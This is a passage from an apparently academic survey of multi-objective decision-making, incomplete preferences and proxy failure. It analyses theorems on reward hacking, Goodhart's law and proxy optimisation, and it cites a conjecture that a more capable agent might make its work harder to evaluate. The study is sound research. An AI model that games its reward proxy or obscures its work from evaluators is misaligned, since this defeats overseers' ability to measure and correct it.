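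*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why. Choosing randomly between two policies can produce any result on the straight line between theirs, so the set of achievable results is convex. If V is the result of a Pareto optimal policy, no achievable result is better than V on every objective. The achievable results and the results that would be better than V on every objective are therefore two convex sets that do not overlap, and a straight line through V separates them (or a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, if there are more than two objectives). The line's slope gives the weights under which no achievable result scores higher than V.

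This argument allows a weight to be zero, in which case a dominated policy might tie with V. Grand-Clément shows that suitable weights that are all positive exist when the set of achievable results has finitely many corners and flat sides, as it does when there are finitely many situations and actions and the objectives differ only in their rewards. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the achievable results are separate points, and there may be no line through V with all the others on one side.

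The corners of the achievable set come from deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that maximising any score that improves whenever one objective improves and none gets worse gives a Pareto optimal policy, even if the score is not a weighted sum. One can always build such a policy by mixing no more deterministic policies than there are objectives, so two are enough for lives and fairness.

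However, a weighted sum may reach a policy only by tying it with others. At w = 9/19, P+, R and every lottery between them score about 5.26, so the weights do not determine the odds. If w is slightly higher, P+ alone scores highest, and if it is slightly lower, R does. To get an even chance of each, a service would have to set the odds by some other means. Qiu and colleagues consider this lack of control a weakness of weighted sums, even where the sums can reach everything.

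### When expected marks mislead

Random policies are not always acceptable. Grand-Clément notes that they can be hard to explain in healthcare, because part of the decision comes from a random number generator. A transplant service might have similar trouble explaining a coin toss to patients.

Expected marks can also be the wrong measure, because the toss yields either P+ or R, never their average. Under Lederman's Negative Dominance, the toss is not better than Q, because neither P+ nor R is better than Q. Q therefore stays maximal even when lotteries are available.

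Ding and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a score when results are uncertain. The first is to average the results and then score the average, and the second is to score each result and then average the scores. The first suits a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over the year and can accept an occasional bad day. The second suits a patient weighing a cure against side effects, because good results for other patients don't compensate her for a bad one.

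*AETDICE* (2026) points out that the two methods agree when the score is a weighted sum. With other scores, they can rank the options differently. Suppose the service scores each plan by its smaller mark. The coin toss has average marks of 5 and 5.5, so scoring the averages gives 5, which beats Q's 4. But P+ scores 1 and R scores 0, so averaging their scores gives 0.5, and Q wins.

The difference matters when one objective is to avoid harm. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) observes that scoring the average lets good episodes make up for bad ones. Telling which of the two methods an agent follows requires looking at how much its results vary between episodes, because average reward and average violations don't show it.

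The length of time each score covers also matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) discusses another method, which scores every step separately and adds up the scores. It suits cases where a bad combination is harmful even for a moment. Suppose the service uses P+ one year and R the next. Over the two years it gets 10 for lives and 11 for fairness, so the smaller total is 10, compared with 8 for using Q twice. Adding each year's smaller score instead gives 1 + 0 = 1 for alternating and 4 + 4 = 8 for Q. Whether Q is the better policy depends on whether a fair year can make up for a very unfair one.

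### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation can reach every maximal option without random choices. It measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point, which is usually set slightly above the best available mark on each criterion. It then multiplies each criterion's shortfall by a weight and selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

If the ideal is 11 for both lives and fairness, and both weights are 1/2, the five plans compare as follows:

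| Plan | Shortfall in lives | Shortfall in fairness | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 11 | 5.5 |
| P+ | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| R | 11 | 1 | 5.5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 4 |

With equal weights and equal ideals, the plans are ranked by their smaller mark, and Q comes first. Other weights can put other plans first. Any maximal plan can be reached by making the weights inversely proportional to its shortfalls. For P+, the weights are 10/11 for lives and 1/11 for fairness, which make both weighted shortfalls 10/11. A plan could beat that only with a smaller shortfall on both criteria, but then it would dominate P+, which is impossible because P+ is maximal. The ideal has to be above the best marks because a weight can't be inversely proportional to a shortfall of zero.

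Chebyshev scalarisation also gives more control over lotteries. With equal weights, the best lottery between P+ and R picks P+ with probability 10/19, which makes both expected marks about 5.26. Changing the weights changes the odds gradually, whereas a weighted sum switches abruptly from one plan to the other.

However, the score is not a strict monotone. Suppose a new plan gets 5 for lives and 4 for fairness. It dominates Q, but both have a largest weighted shortfall of 3.5, so they tie and the service might choose Q. Similarly, Grand-Clément proves that for scores based on the smallest mark, no other option can beat a top-scoring one on every criterion, but another may still dominate it. Choosing the tied option with the highest total solves the problem.

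Qiu and colleagues also study a smooth version, in which every shortfall counts to some extent, not only the largest. Among the scoring methods compared in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for learning with several objectives, this version performed most reliably where the undominated results had deep dents.

### A comparison in practice

An algorithm may fail to find an option that maximising its score could in principle select. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares three versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. Two versions estimated a value for each objective and combined the values into a score, one by a weighted sum and the other by Chebyshev scalarisation. Both had to be retrained for every set of weights. The third, Pareto Q-learning, used no weights and learned many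 undominated policies in one run.

The first test was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for treasure and is penalised for every step. More valuable treasures are farther away. Shah and Jeewa chose a version whose ten Pareto optimal solutions form a concave front. They tried 11 sets of weights and averaged the results over ten trials.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
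|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| All ten solutions | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions and missed the other eight, as the geometry predicts. Hypervolume, a common measure of success, barely reflects this failure. It is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, down to a fixed reference point, and the two extreme solutions alone cover 97% of the possible total.

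Geometry cannot explain why Chebyshev scalarisation found only three solutions. The 11 sets of weights may have missed the ones it needed, but training also caused trouble, since both scoring methods found some solutions early and later lost them. Q-learning calculates a policy's value by adding rewards step by step, and Luo and Pappas note that this addition fails for scores other than weighted sums. Shah and Jeewa acknowledge that their Chebyshev method is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto optimal policy.

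In the second test, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal, and nobody knows the full set of Pareto optimal solutions. This time the weighted sum did better, finding 12 solutions to Chebyshev's 9 according to the table of results (the discussion gives 14 and 11) and reaching a hypervolume of 71.38 to Chebyshev's 49. The two methods found entirely different solutions. Pareto Q-learning could not run because it stores values for every combination of situation and action, and Four-Room has too many. Two small test problems are not enough to settle which method is best, but they show that a method that can reach more solutions in theory may still find fewer.

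The choice of score matters less when the objectives hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses Chebyshev scalarisation to improve agent harnesses, the software that lets a language model use tools and carry out tasks. In one search, on a test of secure coding, early rounds produced two undominated harnesses, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any weighted sum with positive weights would also have chosen it.

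## Proofs of proxy failure when the true target is a partial order

Maximising a strict monotone never leads to an option worse than another available one. But many real proxies are not strict monotones, because they leave out part of the target or weigh it wrongly. Several papers prove that optimising such a proxy can end badly, but most of them describe the target with a single function and define a bad outcome as a fall in that function's value. No single function represents a target with incomparable options, so these proofs may not apply to it.

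### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose proxy counts only some of them. More of any feature is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between features. Each feature has a lowest possible value.

In one example, a company recommends content online. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and its utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If the company optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first and then falls. Optimizing any other pair also leads to a loss in the end.

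Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy has its lowest possible value there. Suppose some omitted feature were above its lowest value. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, and spending those resources on a feature that the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

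This proof uses only the proxy and the limit on resources, not the person's utility, so it holds even if her preferences are incomplete. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar shift of effort towards whatever an evaluator checks. It also conjectures that a more capable agent might make its work harder to evaluate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state need not be bad, and their second theorem gives the condition under which it is. The condition concerns the states that reach a given level of utility within the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds on the features. If these states form a closed and bounded set for every level, then no feature can fall without limit while utility stays above any fixed level. Optimising any proxy that omits a feature then pushes utility below any chosen level, as long as the omitted feature can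 fall far enough. The converse also holds. Unlike the first theorem, this one needs a utility function, because it refers to levels of utility.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this condition Compactness and argues that it is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources require that

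2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Suppose true utility is x + y and the proxy is x. Maximising the proxy leads to the state (4.25, 0), because 2 to the power 4.25 is about 19. If the starting state is (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it is (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee harm. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value. For example, an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1 ranks the states as x + y does, and the proxy fails just as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

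Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value. The state that maximises the proxy is then not the best one.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lowest value at the start, and every feasible state in which it has its lowest value is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than they were.

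Actual Balance requires only an order of states, and Neth correctly remarks that this order "need not be complete". By the first theorem, the final state gives every omitted feature its lowest value, and Actual Balance directly implies that such a state is worse than the starting state. The proof therefore doesn't require representing the target with numbers. However, Neth doesn't examine how easily an incomplete order can satisfy Actual Balance.

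### Neth's example with a range of weights

The following calculation extends Neth's example to an incomplete target. Each state's score is wx + (1 − w)y, and every weight w from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible. Neth's utility function ranks the states the same way as w = 0.5.

Suppose the optimisation starts at (2, 4), which uses all the resources, and moves along the frontier, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is exactly 20. On the frontier y = log₂(20 − 2ˣ), so the score is

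wx + (1 − w) log₂(20 − 2ˣ).

Its slope as x rises is

w − (1 − w) · 2ˣ / (20 − 2ˣ).

The slope is positive when 2ˣ is below 20w and negative when it is above, so the score peaks at x = log₂(20w). The peak is at 2.58 for w = 0.3 and at 3.81 for w = 0.7, and the other admissible weights have their peaks in between. The effect of raising x therefore depends on where the state is:

- Below 2.58, raising x improves the score at every admissible weight.
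- Between 2.58 and 3.81, raising x lowers the score at w = 0.3 and improves it at w = 0.7. Any two frontier states in this range are incomparable.
- Beyond 3.81, raising x lowers the score at every admissible weight.

| State (x, y) | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 3.40 | 2.60 |
| (2.58, 3.81) | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| (3.81, 2.58) | 2.95 | 3.44 |
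| (4.25, 0) | 1.27 | 2.97 |

The final state, (4.25, 0), is worse than (3, 3), because it scores at most 2.97 while (3, 3) scores 3 at every weight. Actual Balance therefore holds, narrowly, for a start at (3, 3). But the final state is incomparable with (2, 4), because it scores lower at w = 0.3 and higher at w = 0.7. Someone who starts at (2, 4) cannot say that the optimisation made things worse overall, even though its last stretch, from x = 3.81 onwards, made things worse at every admissible weight.

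If the target is Pareto dominance alone, every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible. The state (4.25, 0) has a higher x than any other feasible state, so none dominates it. Maximising x is therefore not a failure under this target, whatever the starting state.

The same is true of every proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Suppose a state S maximises the proxy and another feasible state T dominates it. T has at least as much of every feature that the proxy counts, but it cannot have more of any of them, or its proxy score would be higher. So T has the same proxy score as S but more of some omitted feature, which must be above its lowest value in T. Moving resources from that feature to one that the proxy counts would raise the proxy above its maximum, which is impossible. Under bare dominance, maximising a proxy that omits features therefore never leads to a state that another feasible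 state dominates, even though it drives every omitted feature as low as possible.

Proofs of harm therefore require a target that rules out extreme trade-offs. A weight of 1 on x violates Compactness, because y can fall without limit while x stays high. Weights between 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy it, so if y can fall far enough, maximising x is guaranteed to cause harm at every weight in that range. For instance, if y could fall to −2, maximising x would lead to (4.30, −2), which is worse than (2, 4) at every admissible weight. The scores are closest at w = 0.7, where they are 2.41 and 2.60.

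### What counts as getting worse

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure proxy failure as the drop in true reward from its highest point during optimisation to the end. They paired true rewards with proxies in many small simulated environments and found such a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

A partial order gives no rewards to subtract, but we can still check whether some earlier state was better than the final one. By this test, maximising x from (2, 4) fails, because the path passes through (3.32, 3.32), which is better than the final state at every admissible weight. A stricter test is whether any feasible state is better than the final one, including states the optimisation never passed through. This corresponds to Minimal Balance, with maximal states in place of those with the highest utility. Minimal Balance holds for weights from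 0.3 to 0.7 but not for bare dominance, under which (4.25, 0) is itself maximal.

Incompleteness also makes it harder to say when to stop. Neth suggests stopping once true utility starts to fall, but admits that people may find it hard to tell when that is. With an incomplete target, even perfect measurement doesn't determine a single stopping point. Every step up to x = 2.58 is an improvement and every step from 3.81 on is a mistake, but the steps in between are neither.

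Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping method would pick the cautious end of this range. It assumes that the true reward lies within a known angle of the proxy and stops optimization before any reward within that angle could fall. Their set of possible rewards represents uncertainty about a single true reward, whereas the admissible weights here are all part of the target, but the calculation is similar.

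Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy during optimisation, so that the robot always trades the feature that matters least at the margin for the one that matters most. Starting from (2, 4), the robot trades y for x under every admissible weight until x reaches 2.58. Between x = 2.58 and x = 3.81, which feature matters more depends on the weight.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

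In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round, and unhackable otherwise. This test doesn't depend on where optimisation starts or which path it takes.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a true reward of 1 for each room it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random. If it can choose at random, the proxy ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen for certain, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

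This happens in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof is simplest if the robot can draw lots at the start and then stick to the result:

1. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither it nor the true reward is constant. Some policy is then best by both, and another is worst by both.
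2. Mixing these two policies gives every level of reward in between. So any policy X has the same true reward as a mixture with some chance a of the best policy, and the same proxy score as a mixture with some chance b.
3. If a and b differed, a mixture halfway between the two would beat X by one measure and lose to it by the other. The proxy would then be hackable.
4. So a and b are always equal, and the two measures rank all policies in the same way.

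Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that randomise separately at each step. It still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem assumes a single true reward. Suppose instead that the target consists of several true rewards, R₁ to Rₘ, and that one policy is better than another when its expected reward is at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. A short proof extending Skalse and colleagues' setting shows that non-trivial safe proxies then exist, even over all stochastic policies.

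Take any weighted sum of the true rewards with positive weights c₁ to cₘ. Expected rewards add up, so a policy's expected score is

c₁J₁ + … + cₘJₘ,

where Jᵢ is its expected reward under Rᵢ. A better policy is lower on no term and higher on at least one, so this sum is a strict monotone. It never reverses a preference or turns one into a tie. If the target ranks at least one policy above another, the sum is not constant. If the target also leaves some pair incomparable, the sum is not equivalent to the target, because it gives that pair a verdict.

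Suppose two people share the robot's house and the target contains only the preferences they agree on. The first person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 3, 1 and 1, and the second values them at 1, 1 and 3.

| | Clean the attic | Clean the bedroom and kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| First person's reward | 3 | 2 |
| Second person's reward | 1 | 4 |
| Sum with weights 1 and 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum with weights 4 and 1 | 13 | 12 |

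Both sums preserve every preference that the two people share, but they give opposite rankings for this open comparison. Since neither sum is constant and they rank policies differently, Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that each is hackable relative to the other. But they reverse each other only on policies that are incomparable in the target. A designer who chooses either sum makes no mistake by the target, but the target gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

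Weighted sums are also essentially the only safe reward functions. If the target contains at least one strict preference and the robot may use any stochastic policy, a reward function that never reverses a preference must rank policies in the same way as a weighted sum of the true rewards with no negative weights.

1. Every expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If a policy gives every action some chance, it can change slightly in any direction that the environment allows.
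2. By assumption, the proxy never falls when a change improves the target.
3. It also never falls when a change leaves every true reward as it was. Adding a tiny improvement to such a change makes the whole an improvement, so the proxy doesn't fall. This remains true as the added improvement shrinks to nothing.
4. So the proxy never falls unless at least one true reward falls. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, a linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the others with no negative weights.

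With only one true reward (m = 1), the weight is either zero, which makes the proxy constant, or positive, which makes the proxy equivalent to the true reward. This special case is Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

The result also identifies unsafe proxies. No weighted sum of the two people's rewards counts only the attic, because both value the bedroom and neither weight can be negative. A proxy that counts only the attic must therefore reverse some preference they share. For example, both people would rather have the bedroom and kitchen clean for certain than a 60% chance of a clean attic, but the proxy ranks the gamble higher. The first person values the clean bedroom and kitchen at 2 and the gamble at 1.8, while the second values them at 4 and 0.6.

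Neth's example follows the same rule. His proxy puts a weight of 1 on x, which is admissible under bare dominance but not if the weights must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A proxy with any weight in that range would stop at a maximal state.

This guarantee covers only the rewards that the designer includes. If a third person lives in the house and the sum leaves out her reward, it can reverse preferences that all three share. However, a hackable proxy doesn't always cause harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

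### Proxies that count every feature

A proxy can include every feature that matters and still fail if it weights them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every feature that people value but may trade them off at different rates than people do. They prove that such a proxy can lead to any state on the Pareto frontier, including the one that people value least. In their example, a restaurant's AI system optimizes for both meals served and customer satisfaction, but ends up maximizing meals and giving up satisfaction completely.

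In Neth's example, the proxy 0.95x + 0.05y includes both features, but it peaks at x = log₂ 19, or about 4.25, where y is 0. Maximizing it therefore leads to the same state as maximizing x alone. Adding the missing feature to a proxy doesn't help if its weight is too small.

Cross and colleagues measure harm with a single human value function. They call a proxy catastrophic to a given level if unlimited optimisation is guaranteed to reduce expected human value to that level or lower. Under bare dominance, their tradeoff proxies are all strict monotones and none fails. If the target is more definite, a tradeoff proxy can fail by leading to a frontier state that is not maximal, such as (4.25, 0) when the weights must lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

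A proxy can be correct almost everywhere and still lead to catastrophe. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. Its values match people's for three of the settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. In any finite world where people regard no state as perfect, one such error is enough for catastrophe. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how rarely and slightly proxies are allowed to differ from human values, because the error can be a thin spike at the worst state.

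This construction also works for partial orders. It starts with a strict monotone and raises the score of any one non-maximal state above all the others. Optimisation then leads to a state that is worse than some other, though the order doesn't measure how much worse. Cross and colleagues stress that their results prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

### Proxies with random errors

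El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as a measurement with an error:

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. They ask how M and G are related among the options with the highest values of M. If the error is independent of the goal, the answer depends on the tails of their distributions, that is, on how common extreme values are.

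If the goal G and the errors both follow normal distributions, the correlation between the measure M and G among the top options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If G is spread evenly between two limits and the errors follow an exponential distribution, G improves up to a point and then levels off, and further selection doesn't help. If large errors are much more common, as under a power law with a thicker tail than G's, the correlation can turn negative. The highest values of M then come mostly from large errors, and further selection does harm.

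A high overall correlation between a proxy and its target gives limited protection when selection is narrow. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with thick-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.99 may not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. They also look at the average value of the goal among the top options, because the correlation alone can be misleading. When the distributions are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation falls to zero while the average goal keeps rising, a case they call benign. In the strong case, the average goal falls to its lowest possible value, as in their example of a thick-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is lower. Surprisingly,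 the fall is faster when the error's tail is thinner.

Both papers require G to be a number, because otherwise one can't subtract it from M, average it or correlate it with anything. If a target has a range of admissible weights, one can apply the analysis to each weighted score separately, but the results may conflict.

For example, suppose that x follows a normal distribution with mean zero across the options, and that y = −kx + z, where z is independent normal noise with mean zero. On average, then, each extra unit of x costs k units of y. The proxy is x. A weighted score is

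wx + (1 − w)y = (w − (1 − w)k)x + (1 − w)z.

Selecting for high x raises the average of x without limit and leaves the average of z at zero. The average score therefore rises if w − (1 − w)k is positive and falls if it is negative. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, it rises at every weight if k is below 3/7 and falls at every weight if k is above 7/3. If k = 1, it rises without limit at w = 0.7 and falls without limit at w = 0.3. The same selection is benign by one admissible score and strongly harmful by another, so the target does not determine whether the proxy fails.

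Averages still have a clear meaning if the preferences extend to lotteries and have an expected multi-utility representation, because those preferences compare expected scores one function at a time. Correlations with the proxy lack a clear meaning even then, because adding a weighted average of two functions to the set leaves the preferences unchanged but adds another correlation.

### Distance from the Pareto front

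When a target has a utility function, researchers often measure mistakes by regret, the utility of the best option minus that of the chosen one. A partial order may have no best option, so researchers have proposed several substitutes for regret.

One is the Pareto gap, which Guan and Xu (2026) define in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* as the smallest amount that, when added to each of an option's marks, stops other options from dominating it. Among the transplant service's plans, D has marks of 3 and 3 and Q has marks of 4 and 4, so D has a gap of 1.

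But the gap can be zero for a dominated option. Plan P saves 10 lives and has a fairness mark of 0. P+ dominates it because it also saves 10 lives but has a fairness mark of 1. Adding any positive amount to both of P's marks gives it more lives than any other plan, so its gap is zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that the gap is zero exactly when no other option is better on every criterion. They also show that the gap equals the advantage of the best Pareto optimal alternative under the weights most favourable to the chosen option.

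Any option that is best on a single criterion therefore has a gap of zero. Guan and Xu use this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns about their rewards. Their algorithm looks for a criterion with a clear winner and then always chooses that winner. On data from the music service Spotify, it reduced the total gap by a factor of at least 111 compared with other methods, though on some of the data they tested, its choices were less fair across the criteria. The gap is a flawed measure of proxy failure because it is zero for an agent that optimises one criterion and ignores the rest.

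A related measure uses total rewards over many rounds, when an opponent may have chosen the rewards in advance. Guan and Xu (2026) point out in *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* that adding a criterion on which all options always score the same makes this measure zero for every policy.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) compares the gap with a simpler measure, the expected number of times an agent chooses a dominated option. This measure correctly counts choosing P as a mistake, but it gives trivial and serious mistakes the same weight.

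Neither measure can detect harm in (4.25, 0) under bare dominance, because nothing dominates it. Ararat and Tekin (2021), in *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, replace dominance with orders that admit fewer weights, including orders in which every criterion must receive at least a given share. They illustrate the need for this with radiotherapy. Four treatments have these marks for effect on the tumour and for sparing healthy tissue:

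| Treatment | Effect on tumour | Healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |

None of the treatments dominates another, although treatment 3 does nothing and treatment 4 destroys all the surrounding tissue. If each criterion must have a weight of at least about 0.29, only treatments 1 and 2 remain maximal. Ararat and Tekin define gaps for such orders too. *FraPPE* (2025) also represents incomplete preferences over objectives by narrowing or widening the set of changes that count as improvements.

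### The worst case over weights

Another substitute is the largest regret under any admissible weight. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses this for a set of possible reward functions and recommends the minimax-regret policy, the one whose largest regret is smallest. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same idea to a finite set of possible environments, which may differ in the effects of actions as well as in rewards.

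The states in Neth's example have the following gaps and largest regrets for weights from 0.3 to 0.7. A state's gap here is the smallest amount that, when added to both its x and its y, leaves no feasible state better than it.

| State (x, y) | Gap | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| (2.58, 3.81) | 0 | 0.49 |
| (3, 3) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 0 | 0.12 |
| (3.81, 2.58) | 0 | 0.49 |
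| (4.25, 0) | 0.47 | 2.17 |

The feasible states form a convex set, so the gap is also the smallest regret at any admissible weight. For (4.25, 0), regret ranges from 0.47 at w = 0.7 to 2.17 at w = 0.3. (This shortcut fails when the options are separate points. Plan Q has a gap of zero, but no weighted sum puts it first.)

If one state is better than another, its regret is no higher at any admissible weight, so neither its smallest nor its largest regret is higher. But only the smallest regret, the gap, shows whether a state is a mistake. The states (2.58, 3.81) and (3.32, 3.32) are both maximal, yet both have positive largest regrets, because no state is best at every weight. The largest regret of (2.58, 3.81) is even higher than that of (3, 3), which is not maximal.

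The largest regret also ranks states that the target leaves incomparable. It puts (2, 4) well ahead of (4.25, 0), and so appears to show that maximising x from (2, 4) does harm. But this ranking depends on the scale of each score. The scores at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 are enough to represent the target, and multiplying either by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. Tripling the score at w = 0.7 raises the largest regret of (2, 4) to 2.52 but leaves that of (4.25, 0) at 2.17, which reverses the ranking.

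One can also choose the option whose lowest score is highest, as Grand-Clément does for uncertain rewards. Efficient methods can find the best policy when a finite list of linear inequalities describes the possible rewards, though that policy may have to randomise. But this rule depends even more than regret does on how one writes down the scores, because adding the same constant to every option's value on one score can change which option has the highest minimum but leaves regret unchanged.

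The gap avoids both problems because it depends only on which states are better than which others, and rescaling the scores or adding constants to them doesn't change that.

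## Experiments on what people and language models choose

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that a target can have gaps and cycles. Experiments could show whether real people have them, but the usual kind of experiment cannot.

### What a forced choice hides

Most experiments on preferences require participants to pick one of two options, as people often do when they compare a language model's answers. A participant's choice then looks like a preference even if she cannot rank the options. Asking her again helps only a little, because if she switches, she may be unable to rank them, find them equally good, have made a mistake or have changed her mind.

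More data of the same kind will not distinguish these explanations. Suppose the transplant service prefers P+ to P, cannot rank either against Q, and tosses a coin when it must choose between options it cannot rank. It will always pick P+ over P, and it will pick each of them over Q half the time. Another service has complete preferences but switches at random, with equal probability, between the rankings P+ > P > Q and Q > P+ > P. Its choices will have the same frequencies.

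Other designs give the participant something else to do. She might pay a small fee to postpone the choice, or let a random device choose for her while the experimenter improves one option step by step. The explanations then make different predictions:

| If the participant | Repeated forced choices | Paying to postpone | Using the random device |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds the options equally good | may switch | no | at one step at most |
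| cannot rank them | may switch | perhaps | perhaps at several steps |
| makes mistakes | switches now and then | now and then | now and then |
| has changing tastes | switches | yes, if she expects to know better later | at one step at most, while her taste stays the same |
| likes to leave things to chance | may switch | no | at several steps |

### Paying to postpone

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) describes an early experiment by the economists Danan and Ziegelmeyer. Participants put off choices between gambles and sure amounts until a later session, even when waiting had a small cost. Someone who finds two options equally good has no reason to pay that cost, because she loses nothing by picking either now.

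Costa‐Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with real goods. Some participants had to choose from every menu, while others could defer at a small cost. When those who could defer did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of participants who had to choose. One reason may be that people defer the hard choices and make fewer mistakes on the easy ones that remain.

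*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), the full article on these experiments, reports that most participants who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by choosing inconsistently. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained the choices of most of these participants better than complete preferences did. In the model that fits them, a person picks an option only if they consider it at least as good as every other option, and otherwise defers.

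Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that a participant may pay to wait for other reasons, such as wanting to keep her options open or expecting to learn more about her own tastes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some signs of such learning among the participants who had to choose.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl's main experiment used two urns, each with 100 balls that were either red or black. A participant picked a colour and won €15 for drawing it. One urn had a known mix, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 choices. The other urn had an unknown mix that stayed the same. For each choice, the participant could take either urn or let a fair random device choose between them.

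Suppose she bets on red and thinks the unknown urn gives her a 40% chance of winning. She then prefers the known urn if it has 45 or more red balls and the unknown urn if the known one has 35 or fewer. The urns are equally good only when the known one has exactly 40. If she uses the device at both 40 and 45, a small improvement to the known urn has not made her prefer it, so by the small improvement test the two urns were not equally good to her.

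Cettolin and Riedl left out 20 of the 55 participants because they had made an obviously bad choice at the first or last step, such as turning down a certain win. Among the other 35, 23% never used the device, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice. The results for all 55 were similar.

Two further experiments tested whether participants were being careless. In one, a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn. Carelessness should have caused repeated use of the device here too, but 90% of the participants kept in the analysis used it at most once. In the other, the unknown urn paid €20 instead of €15. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and thinks the urn's chance of winning is between 33% and 47% should find it hard to compare with known chances of 35% to 45% when it pays €15, and 45% to 60% when it pays €20. Participants did use the device at higher known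 chances when the urn paid €20.

However, the button for the device read "I am indifferent between the two urns", so the participants never said that they could not rank them. Some may also have wanted the coin toss as a hedge against a bad mix in the unknown urn. Such a person has complete preferences and prefers the coin toss to either urn.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019) addressed this problem in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* with a new experiment, which, as Halevy and colleagues explain, measured what people would pay to randomise. Someone who likes the mixture best should be willing to pay a little for it, but someone who cannot rank the urns need not be. About half of the participants in the first experiment had made choices that the usual models of complete preferences do not allow. Of these, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as if they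 liked to randomise, and the rest fit both explanations. Incompleteness is therefore the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants.

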